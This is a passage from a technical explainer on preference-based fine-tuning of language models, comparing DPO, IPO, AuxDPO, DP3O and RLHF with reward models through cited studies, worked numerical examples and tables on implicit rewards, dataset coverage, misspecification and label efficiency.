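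Small errors in the labels also change the factor a lot. If A had won 75% of the labels instead of 80%, the factor at β = 0.1 would be 3^10, or about 59,000, which is about 18 times smaller.

C doesn't appear in the loss at all. The labels fix only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and any amount of probability can go to C without changing the loss. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. All three policies below then fit the labels equally well at β = 0.1:

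| Probability of C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C | Place of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.35 | −1.74 | 0.11 | First |
| 33% | 0.07 | −1.32 | 0.00 | Second |
| 0.000001% | 0.11 | −1.28 | −1.73 | Last |

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove the same point for a related loss. If the dataset never includes one of three possible responses, infinitely many policies are optimal. The KL penalty in the original objective would have ruled out most of them, because it averages over all of the policy's possible outputs. The DPO loss keeps the penalty only as a ratio for each labelled response, so it has no term that keeps the probability of an unlabelled response close to the reference model's.

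In practice, training still produces one policy. Every update for A and B also changes the probability of C, by an amount that depends on the network's shared weights, how similar the texts are and when the developer stops training, none of which reflects a judgement about C. How much this matters depends on coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent what the trained policy will write.

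One more comparison would determine C's reward relative to A and B. If C beat B in 60% of labels, the gap between them would be ln 1.5, or 0.41. Reward differences add in the Bradley-Terry model, so A would lead C by 0.98, and the model would predict that 73% of annotators prefer A to C, although nobody compared the two. In general, the labels fix the reward differences between all responses connected by a chain of comparisons. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, each chain is a single comparison, and for all other responses the policy relies on generalizing from other prompts.

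### Unanimous labels

If A wins every label, no finite gap minimizes the loss. The loss is 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The best policy gives B zero probability at any β, as Azar and colleagues point out. With unanimous labels, β can no longer set the distance from the reference model, which is the role Lambert describes for it in DPO.

Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of all annotators would prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and five will do so about a third of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous, so if a response appears once and loses, one person's choice is enough to make its best-fitting probability zero.

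Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three responses and three labels, in which the first response beat the other two and the second beat the third. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps and repeated the run with ten random seeds. By the end of training, the DPO policy produced only the first response, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

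A language model rarely gets that far. It can't adjust each response separately, similar pairs with opposite labels push its probabilities in opposite directions, and developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data. RLHF also has some protection, even though its reward model has the same infinite optimum. Developers regularize the reward model, and Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfit keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

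Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). They show that, under Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log odds that a response wins a comparison. Log odds have no upper limit, and they reward improvements near certainty heavily: raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% is worth more than five times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO maximizes the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair is

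$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Each label therefore has a finite target: the policy's log odds should exceed the reference model's by 1/(2β). Going past the target raises the loss. When labels conflict, the targets average out, so if a share *p* of the labels favour A, the log odds rise by (2*p* − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1 the two methods compare as follows:

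| Share of labels for A | Rise in the odds of A over B with DPO | With IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 1 million times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9 × 10^19 times | 134 times |
| 100% | No limit | 148 times |

β means something different in each method, so a developer would not normally use the same value for both. The important difference is in the last two rows, where IPO's odds level off and DPO's don't. In the toy experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts the same explanation, describing DPO's implicit reward as unbounded and therefore able to dominate the KL term.

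A bounded target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO adds a constant margin to that preference. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write B as A, multiplying the odds of A over B by 148 still leaves B almost seven times as likely, even though the policy has reached the lowest possible loss. DPO can have the same problem when its fitted gap is small. If 60% of labels were for A, B would still be 17 times as likely. In both cases the implicit reward ranks A above B, but the policy remains more likely to write B. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of responses and left language models to later work.

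### What enters the dataset before the labels

Annotators can only choose between the responses they receive. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset as the product of three distributions: one for the prompts, one for the pair of responses given the prompt, and one for the label given both. Annotators supply the labels and often write the prompts, but language models usually generate the responses. The paper calls the ways paired responses differ the dataset's *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict the labels its *expressed preferences*. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels can show whether people prefer formality.

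Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, with settings that make the output more random, while Community Alignment used one model, prompted to write four responses that reflect diverse values. Pairs in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether a response recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. Policies trained on the two datasets would therefore learn about different choices, even if the same people had labelled both datasets.

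What a model learns from preference labels also depends on the prompts. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasized sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win, after controlling for length. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is not an obvious explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators disliked an unwanted digression, but a model trained on their labels could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it.

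Developers also have to choose a reference model, because the implicit reward measures change relative to it. DPO's derivation assumes that the reference model generated the labelled responses, which is often untrue when developers reuse a public dataset. When the model that generated the responses isn't available, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that as the reference, which reduces the mismatch.

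### When the policy cannot represent the reward

If the policy could represent any reward, the number of times each pair appears in the dataset would not matter, since with enough labels every reward gap would settle at its correct value. But a language model can't set every gap independently, because the possible prompts and responses vastly outnumber its billions of weights.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers that it can give. They prove that DPO then picks, among the rewards that the policy can represent, the one that minimizes

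$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\big\|\,p_{x,y,y'}\big)$$

where *n* is the number of labels on a pair, *p*\* is the true probability that one response beats the other, *p* is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and d_KL measures the error between the two. Pairs with more labels count for more, so the answer depends on the way the developer sampled pairs as well as on what people prefer.

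In their example, one prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is its only adjustable parameter, so it can make response 1 more likely only by making response 2 less likely. Suppose almost all the labels compare responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is better than response 3, so DPO raises θ to fit those labels. This lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three.

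The outcome for other mixtures of labels follows from the same formulas. At β = 1, with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, they give:

| Training | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on 1 against 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on 1 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
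| DPO, nearly all labels on 2 against 3 | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.75 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Every DPO row uses labels from the same population with the same preferences. In the first DPO row, training makes the policy worse than the model it started from. More labels of the same kind, a better optimizer, or a reference model that spreads its probability more evenly would not help. The policy with the highest reward also falls short on the shared objective, because it has drifted further from the reference model than β = 1 justifies.

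RLHF's average reward can't end up below 2.00 here if its reward model is accurate. Leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and incurs no KL penalty, so any change that the objective favours must raise the average reward. The comparison assumes a perfect reward model for RLHF and a one-parameter policy for DPO, and the guarantee doesn't hold for two-stage training on a flawed reward model.

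The one-parameter policy is an extreme case, chosen to make the reversal easy to see. The general analysis is limited because Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference model, where they can treat the possible rewards as a flat surface. At β = 0.1, the policy may move well outside that region. The theorem about weighting by the number of labels doesn't need this assumption.

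The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every labelled response during training. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty restricts them to adjustments that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. The method still uses a fixed dataset and needs neither a reward model nor rollouts.

In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with AI labels, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. After training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The gains over DPO suggest that it fails to use some of the useful information in a fixed dataset.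 They are weaker evidence that misspecification is the reason, since AuxDPO's extra variables could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in individual labels.

### Describing a dataset's preferences before training

Because so many choices affect the implicit reward, a developer may want to know what a dataset favours before training on it. Reading thousands of pairs of long responses is impractical. A trained reward model can predict the labels, but its scores don't show why one response was preferred over another.

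Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a dataset into a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a model labels responses according to principles that people have written. The inverse procedure starts from the labels:

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
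2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which response it favours, or that it is irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that hurt the prediction or rarely apply, and keeps the ones with the most correct predictions after subtracting the wrong ones.

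To test the list, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and measure how many of the original labels the model reproduces. This test is weak on ordinary preferences, because a model without the list already matches most people's preferences. So they also reversed every label in a sample from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements. Without a list, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 other pairs. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, it matched 34% without a list and 61% with one.

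The method can recover preferences that go against the model's own tendencies, though it left about a third of the labels unexplained. The result also depends on which model applies the list. With the same principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels. The researchers describe the compression as lossy and non-unique, so a different list might reproduce the labels equally well.

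*What's in My Human Feedback?* starts from the responses instead. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few entries in a learned list of features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature based on pairs where it is strong, and a second model checks the name on other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

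Applying the method to seven datasets revealed preferences that contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 points, and users often chose the unsafe alternative. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and a policy trained on the mixture fits a compromise between their preferences that depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

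Prompted by the LMArena finding, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. They didn't train a policy with DPO on the corrected labels. DPO fits the same labels with the same kind of loss, so a similar effect is likely, but its size is unknown.

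The features partly explain the labels. They scored 0.67 on a common measure of prediction, on which chance scores 0.5, while a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.77. When annotators in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, at least one active feature matched the reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the unsafe ones on LMArena. However, the features are only correlated with the labels, and annotators may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany the features. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers excluded mathematics, coding and other questions with a right answer.

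Only the final regression uses the labels, so a developer can run the earlier steps on unlabelled pairs, see which differences the annotators would be choosing between, and generate other responses before paying for any labels.

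## What a separately trained reward model adds

Suppose two developers start with the same fixed dataset and the same fine-tuned model. One trains the policy with DPO, and the other trains a reward model on the labels and uses it to score rollouts. The second developer often ends up with the better policy, even though the data processing inequality implies that the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from.

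Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons with this outcome. They prove that under ideal conditions, training with a separate reward model gives the same result as training without one, and then run experiments to find out why the reward model helps in practice.

### When the two methods give the same policy

Training a reward model means choosing, from the reward functions that the network can represent, the one that makes the labels most likely. DPO chooses in the same way among implicit rewards, the reward functions that a policy can represent. If the two sets are identical, both methods choose the same function when given the same labels. The second stage of RLHF then looks for the best policy for that reward, which is the policy that DPO has already found.

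The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions.
- Every stage of training reaches its exact optimum.
- The ideal policy for the learned reward is one that the policy network can represent.

The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage. Under these assumptions, both methods would make the same mistakes with few labels, so a shortage of labels can't explain the gap by itself. The first assumption also looks plausible, since developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

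### The same labels, checkpoint and optimizer

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap persists when everything else is equal by training models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons from the earlier summarization work. The policies came from Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All runs at a given size started from the same checkpoint, which had been fine-tuned on example summaries.

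For the offline runs, they trained this checkpoint with DPO on the human labels. For the online runs, they did the following:

1. They added one linear layer to the same checkpoint and trained it as a reward model on the same labels.
2. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in the dataset.
3. The reward model ranked the 25, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair.
4. DPO trained the policy on the new pairs, with the same settings and the same number of updates as in the offline runs.

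This amounts to one round of iterative DPO. Both arms used DPO, so the optimizer can't explain any difference between them, as it could in a comparison of DPO with PPO. The online runs used more computation because they also had to generate and score about 2.3 million summaries.

GPT-4o then compared summaries of 600 posts. Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the dataset. They had tuned offline DPO at length, and its scores were well above those in earlier work. Online training also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the human labels, and it helped more than a second pass of DPO over those labels. GPT-4o's particular preferences don't seem to explain the result, because the online policy also scored better on the training objective.

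### Explanations that the experiments count against

One possible explanation is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves because they expose the policy's current mistakes. But they add no new human preferences, and Swamy and colleagues add that a developer who knew the reward could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. Sampling could still make a good policy easier to find.

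Redundant training pairs might help, just as extra clues make a Sudoku easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test a version of that possibility, they generated and scored summaries for additional prompts. This nearly tripled the number of pairs but barely changed the win rate.

Another explanation is that offline training controls drift from the reference model less well, especially when coverage is poor. The researchers accept that this contributes, but both arms of their experiment used the same form of KL control, and in earlier studies adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

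Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data, and the human dataset contains summaries from many systems. The researchers therefore built a narrower dataset, sampling every summary from the starting model and using GPT-4o for every label. Online training still improved the policy that DPO had produced, but it only matched offline DPO when it began from the starting model. That same comparison had favoured online training in the main experiment, so part of the original gap may come from the mismatch between the human dataset and the model's own summaries.

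The last of these explanations, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses, can't account for all of the reward model's advantage. The reward model did choose better summaries from a batch than the implicit reward of a DPO policy, but it was also better at predicting held-out labels from the original dataset, where nothing was unfamiliar. That leaves the question of why the reward model learned more from the same labels.

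### Judging may be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues propose that in preference training, recognizing a good output is often easier than producing one, just as checking that a route visits every city once is easier than finding such a route. A fairly simple function may be enough to recognize a good summary, while a policy writing one has to choose each word based on everything that could follow it.

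This is consistent with the theorem that pairs every reward with a policy, because a reward and its paired policy need not be equally simple. Turning a policy into its implicit reward takes only a logarithm, whereas turning a reward into its best policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a dataset can be large enough for a network to learn the reward but too small for it to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but correspond only to complicated rewards.

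Comparing reward models of different sizes gave some support for this. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

The researchers also predicted that the gap would disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than generating, and tested this on two. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The advantage of online training shrank to about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A network that can predict this score must in effect encode the human summary, so it could also generate it. Online training did not improve results on this task, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

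Both predictions came true, which makes this the best supported of the explanations they considered. But each test also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave any method less room to improve, and a reward model that can't learn ROUGE-L well would fail to help for that reason alone. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with enough labels to determine the policy, but it didn't shrink over the range they tested. They reply that summarization probably needs far more labels than the dataset contains. Nobody has measured the complexity of the two functions directly.

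### When one of the networks is too weak

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that each network can represent what it needs to learn. They give both methods unlimited labels and perfect optimization, and measure the resulting policies by the shared objective, using the true reward. What remains is the effect of each network's limits:

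| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the ideal policy, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | A tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One example shows how the middle two rows arise. In it, a prompt has three responses, two good ones with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and annotators compare every pair equally often. One of the networks can only give the bad response a score halfway between the scores of the two good ones.

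Suppose first that this limitation applies to the policy's log probabilities. The policy can then make the bad response rare only by heavily favouring one good response over the other. Labels that prefer the first good response to the bad one push DPO in one direction, but labels that prefer the second push it equally hard in the other, so the policy stays at the reference model for any value of β. RLHF has the true reward, so its second stage can increase the expected reward by committing to either good response, which makes the bad one rare.

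If the reward model has the limitation instead, the same cancellation makes it give all three responses the same reward. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to improve, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, learns to avoid the bad response. At β = 0.1 the formulas give:

| Limited network | Method | Good response 1 | Good response 2 | Bad response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
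| Policy | DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Policy | RLHF | 99.995% | Almost 0 | 0.005% | 1.00 |
| Reward model | RLHF | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Reward model | DPO | 50% | 50% | 0.002% | 1.00 |

RLHF's advantage in the second row depends on a weak KL penalty. At β = 1, the penalty for committing to one response exceeds the gain in reward, and RLHF also stays at the reference model.

For networks of equal size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to fall short rather than the reward model, because a reward model only has to score the finished response. A policy trained with DPO has to represent, at every token, the value of every possible continuation, and this value mixes the reward with the reference model's behavior. Their argument is consistent with the view that judging is simpler. But the networks aren't always the same size. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model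 with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and this size difference makes a weak reward model more likely.

Online DPO can beat both methods when both networks are too weak, but it requires buying more preference labels. As Shi and colleagues define it, online DPO labels new responses using the true preferences, not a reward model fitted to the old labels. These new labels don't always help. In one example from Shi and colleagues, with a weak policy and an accurate reward model, online DPO did no better than offline DPO, although it used a sampling scheme designed for the purpose.

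They checked the table with GPT-2 Large, an old 774-million-parameter model, and used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. These results match the theory, but the model tested is far smaller than current ones.

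### How many labels each method needs

With a limited dataset, the comparison also depends on how quickly each method's error falls. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies built from d_P features. With n labels, the loss in true reward caused by estimation error scales as

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

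Suppose both feature counts are 1,000 and β is 0.1. With 10,000 labels, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. With 100,000 labels, both give 0.10, and with a million, they give 0.032 for RLHF and 0.010 for DPO. RLHF therefore does better with few labels and DPO with many. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward, DPO's figures are ten times higher and it doesn't match RLHF until there are 10 million labels. The formulas leave out constants and a further loss from the KL penalty, so only the trend is meaningful.

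Shi and colleagues show that a gap can exist even when both networks have the same number of features, d. In their example, the model generates two tokens, and the reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, plus one feature of the pair. Training a reward model requires finding those k weights. The policy's choice of first token must also account for the expected reward from the second, which can depend on all d features, so training the policy can require finding weights for all of them.

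They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between labelled pairs. For DPO, they prove that no estimator can reduce this error below order d/n. Two-stage learning can reach about (k log d)/n, with an estimator that searches for the best set of k features. The table shows both rates for 1,000 features and a million labels. It uses k values of 42 and 75 because Yao, He and Gastpar found that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model.

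| Features that matter (k) | DPO: d/n | Reward model, full search: k log d/n | Reward model, practical method: √(k log d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00007 | 0.008 |
| 42 | 0.0010 | 0.00029 | 0.017 |
| 75 | 0.0010 | 0.00052 | 0.023 |

With 10 relevant features, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's. At the measured levels of sparsity, it is only 2 to 3.5 times smaller. As before, these figures leave out constants.

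The last column limits how far the theorem applies in practice. A full search is impossible at this size, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. A computer can run the method that penalizes the total size of the weights, but that method's upper bound on error shrinks only with the square root of n. DPO's lower bound applies only when n is at least about d², a million labels here, and in that range the practical method's upper bound is always weaker than d/n. Its actual error may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that. Developers also don't normally train reward models with a sparsity penalty, and the theorem covers only two-token responses.

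The experiments favor reward models more strongly than the practical guarantee does. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 labels about which response was safer or better, once as a reward model and once with DPO. Training a reward model made better use of the labels, especially when there were few.

### Why an implicit reward ranks responses less accurately

Several of these arguments rest on the observation that a reward model ranks responses better than a DPO policy's implicit reward does. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports this for responses unlike those in the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause and disputes one version of the idea that generating responses is harder than judging them.

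They prove that a policy can learn to recognize good responses without first learning to write them, so that version doesn't explain why an implicit reward ranks poorly. The policy can score correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin δ while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If both δ and β are 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. A model that produces the right answer once in a billion attempts could therefore rank answers perfectly while producing it fewer than three times in a billion.

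They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward correctly ranked 99.3% of pairs from new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the Pythia model generated no valid routes.

This result is evidence against part of the account by Swamy and colleagues, who argue that the reward model predicts better because what a policy has to learn is more complex. On this task, generating is much harder than judging, yet the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the reward model. The result does not settle their main claim, about how good a policy each method finds from limited labels.

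Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. If annotators prefer an answer in English, training raises the probability of its words. A French translation of that answer has the same meaning but shares few of its tokens, so the translation's implicit reward may stay the same or even fall.

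Experiments on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters supported this. The researchers trained both kinds of scorer on UltraFeedback, then paraphrased or translated the test responses. The reward models were usually more accurate on both the rewritten responses and the original test set. But the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording and doesn't extend to every unfamiliar response.

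Zhang and colleagues found that the two scorers also differ in how readily they fit noise. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for three passes on pairs with randomly assigned winners. The DPO policy memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and its predictions on genuine labels got worse. The reward model's loss stayed near chance level. They attribute this to the output layer, which has about 103 million weights in the policy and 2,048 in the reward model. But the layers below, with over a billion weights, were the same in both, so the test may show that the policy memorizes faster rather than that the reward model can't memorize.

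### Passing the reward model's judgement to DPO

If the benefit comes from the reward model, a developer might be able to keep it without generating rollouts. Zhang and colleagues first tried to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the rollouts. They ran iterative DPO on Pythia 2.8B twice, generating eight responses per prompt each time. They selected the new pairs with a reward model trained on the fixed dataset in one run and with the policy's implicit reward in the other.

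| Training | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O (offline, with a reward model) | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward | 66.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, reward model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The win rates average two comparisons, one with the starting model's responses and one with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without a separate reward model, iterative DPO scored 3.5 points higher than offline DPO. Adding one raised the score by another 5.9 points. On this evidence, the reward model accounts for more than half of the gap, but generating new responses also helps. The judge was also a reward model, larger and trained on human labels, so it may have favoured a scorer built in the same way.

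Their offline method, distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O), uses the reward model to soften the labels. The developer trains the reward model on the fixed dataset and has it predict the probability p̂ that each recorded winner really is better. DPO would treat that probability as 1. DP3O trains the policy towards

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. Suppose the reward model gives the Paris answer with the extra facts a 73% chance of beating the short one. With α = 0, the policy aims for 73%, which means an implicit reward gap of 1. With α = 0.5, it aims for about 87% and a gap of 1.86. With α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. Any smaller α gives the gap a finite target, even when the labels are unanimous.

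DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO because the policy generates no responses during training, but 68% more time than DPO because the developer has to train a reward model. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but in the controlled test it closed only half of the gap. The trained policy was worse when an implicit reward, rather than the separate reward model, supplied the soft labels.

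They also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chat responses, DP3O had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.6% for Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2%. The DPO scores came from an earlier publication, so some of this small difference may reflect how each team trained its models.

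### When a weak reward model loses to DPO

All of these benefits depend on a good enough reward model. Nika and colleagues prove that when the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF keeps a constant error however many labels the developer buys. DPO has an extra error when its model can't represent the ideal policy, but the developer can shrink it by lowering β. Lowering β increases the error from limited data, so this works only if the number of labels also grows.

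Published comparisons disagree on whether DPO or PPO performs better. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO experiments, where PPO used a reward model that started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes. Shi and colleagues consider that reward model relatively weak, and they point to later work on the Tülu 2 models in which PPO with a good reward model beat DPO. This pattern fits their theory, but they classified the reward models after the results were known, and the studies also differed in data and tuning.

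The experiments with DP3O provide a more direct case. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels at random, the reward model learned little that was reliable. Iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19% after the first round to 13% after the second and 11% after the third, while offline DPO reached 38%. In each round, the policy trained on pairs that the faulty reward model had chosen with apparent confidence. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still finished ahead of offline DPO, by 54% to 49%, so the reward model did harm only when it was very poor.

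### Scorers that need few preference labels

A developer can also score rollouts without training a reward model on thousands of comparisons. Where a program can check the answer, as in Wilhelm and Kao's mathematics experiments, no preference labels are needed. But ROUGE-L, another automatic check, needs a human-written summary for every prompt, which takes longer to produce than a preference judgement.

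A rubric can replace most labels for qualities that a program can't check. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as whether a legal answer cites the relevant statute, that a judge applies to each response. Applying one by hand is slow. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took more than twice as long to score a response against a checklist as to compare two responses. An AI judge saves most of that time. A small set of labels can also help with writing the rubric, since Inverse Constitutional AI extracted useful principles from only 65 pairs.

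Unlike a reward model trained on the fixed dataset, an AI judge brings in outside information from its own training, so its preferences may not be the ones the developer wants.

Zhang and colleagues compared such judges with a reward model in a test where a 7-billion-parameter language model defined the true preferences. Each scorer supplied the soft labels for DP3O:

| Scorer | Pairs judged correctly | Win rate of the trained policy over the reference model |
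|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the labels | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| AI judge, fine-tuned to compare responses | 68.3% | 74.8% |
| AI judge, prompt only | 52.2% | 70.4% |

The judge that used only a prompt was barely more accurate than chance. Both AI judges used Gemma 2B, a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about larger judges. The policies also differed much less than the scorers did, which suggests that a scorer's accuracy on pairs only roughly predicts how well it will train a policy.

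A developer who relies on an AI judge can still use some human labels to check the judge's accuracy. With 400 labels, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a judge that is right 52% of the time from one that is right 82% of the time. The developer can do this before paying for any rollouts.

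## What sampling rollouts adds

A rollout adds information about the policy, which changes with every update. A fixed dataset can't show what the policy has begun to generate since the developer collected the responses. But as Swamy and colleagues point out, a rollout scored by a reward model fitted to old labels adds no information about what people prefer.

### Measuring drift

The KL divergence in the shared objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires samples from the policy. Suppose the reference model generates answers A and B 49.95% of the time each and an odd answer C 0.1% of the time. After training, the policy generates C 99% of the time and A and B 0.5% of the time each. In 100 rollouts, C would appear about 99 times, each time with a log ratio of ln(0.99/0.001), or 6.9, and the estimated divergence would be about 6.8. Scoring only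 stored copies of A and B would show that both had become about 100 times less likely, but not that the probability had moved to C.

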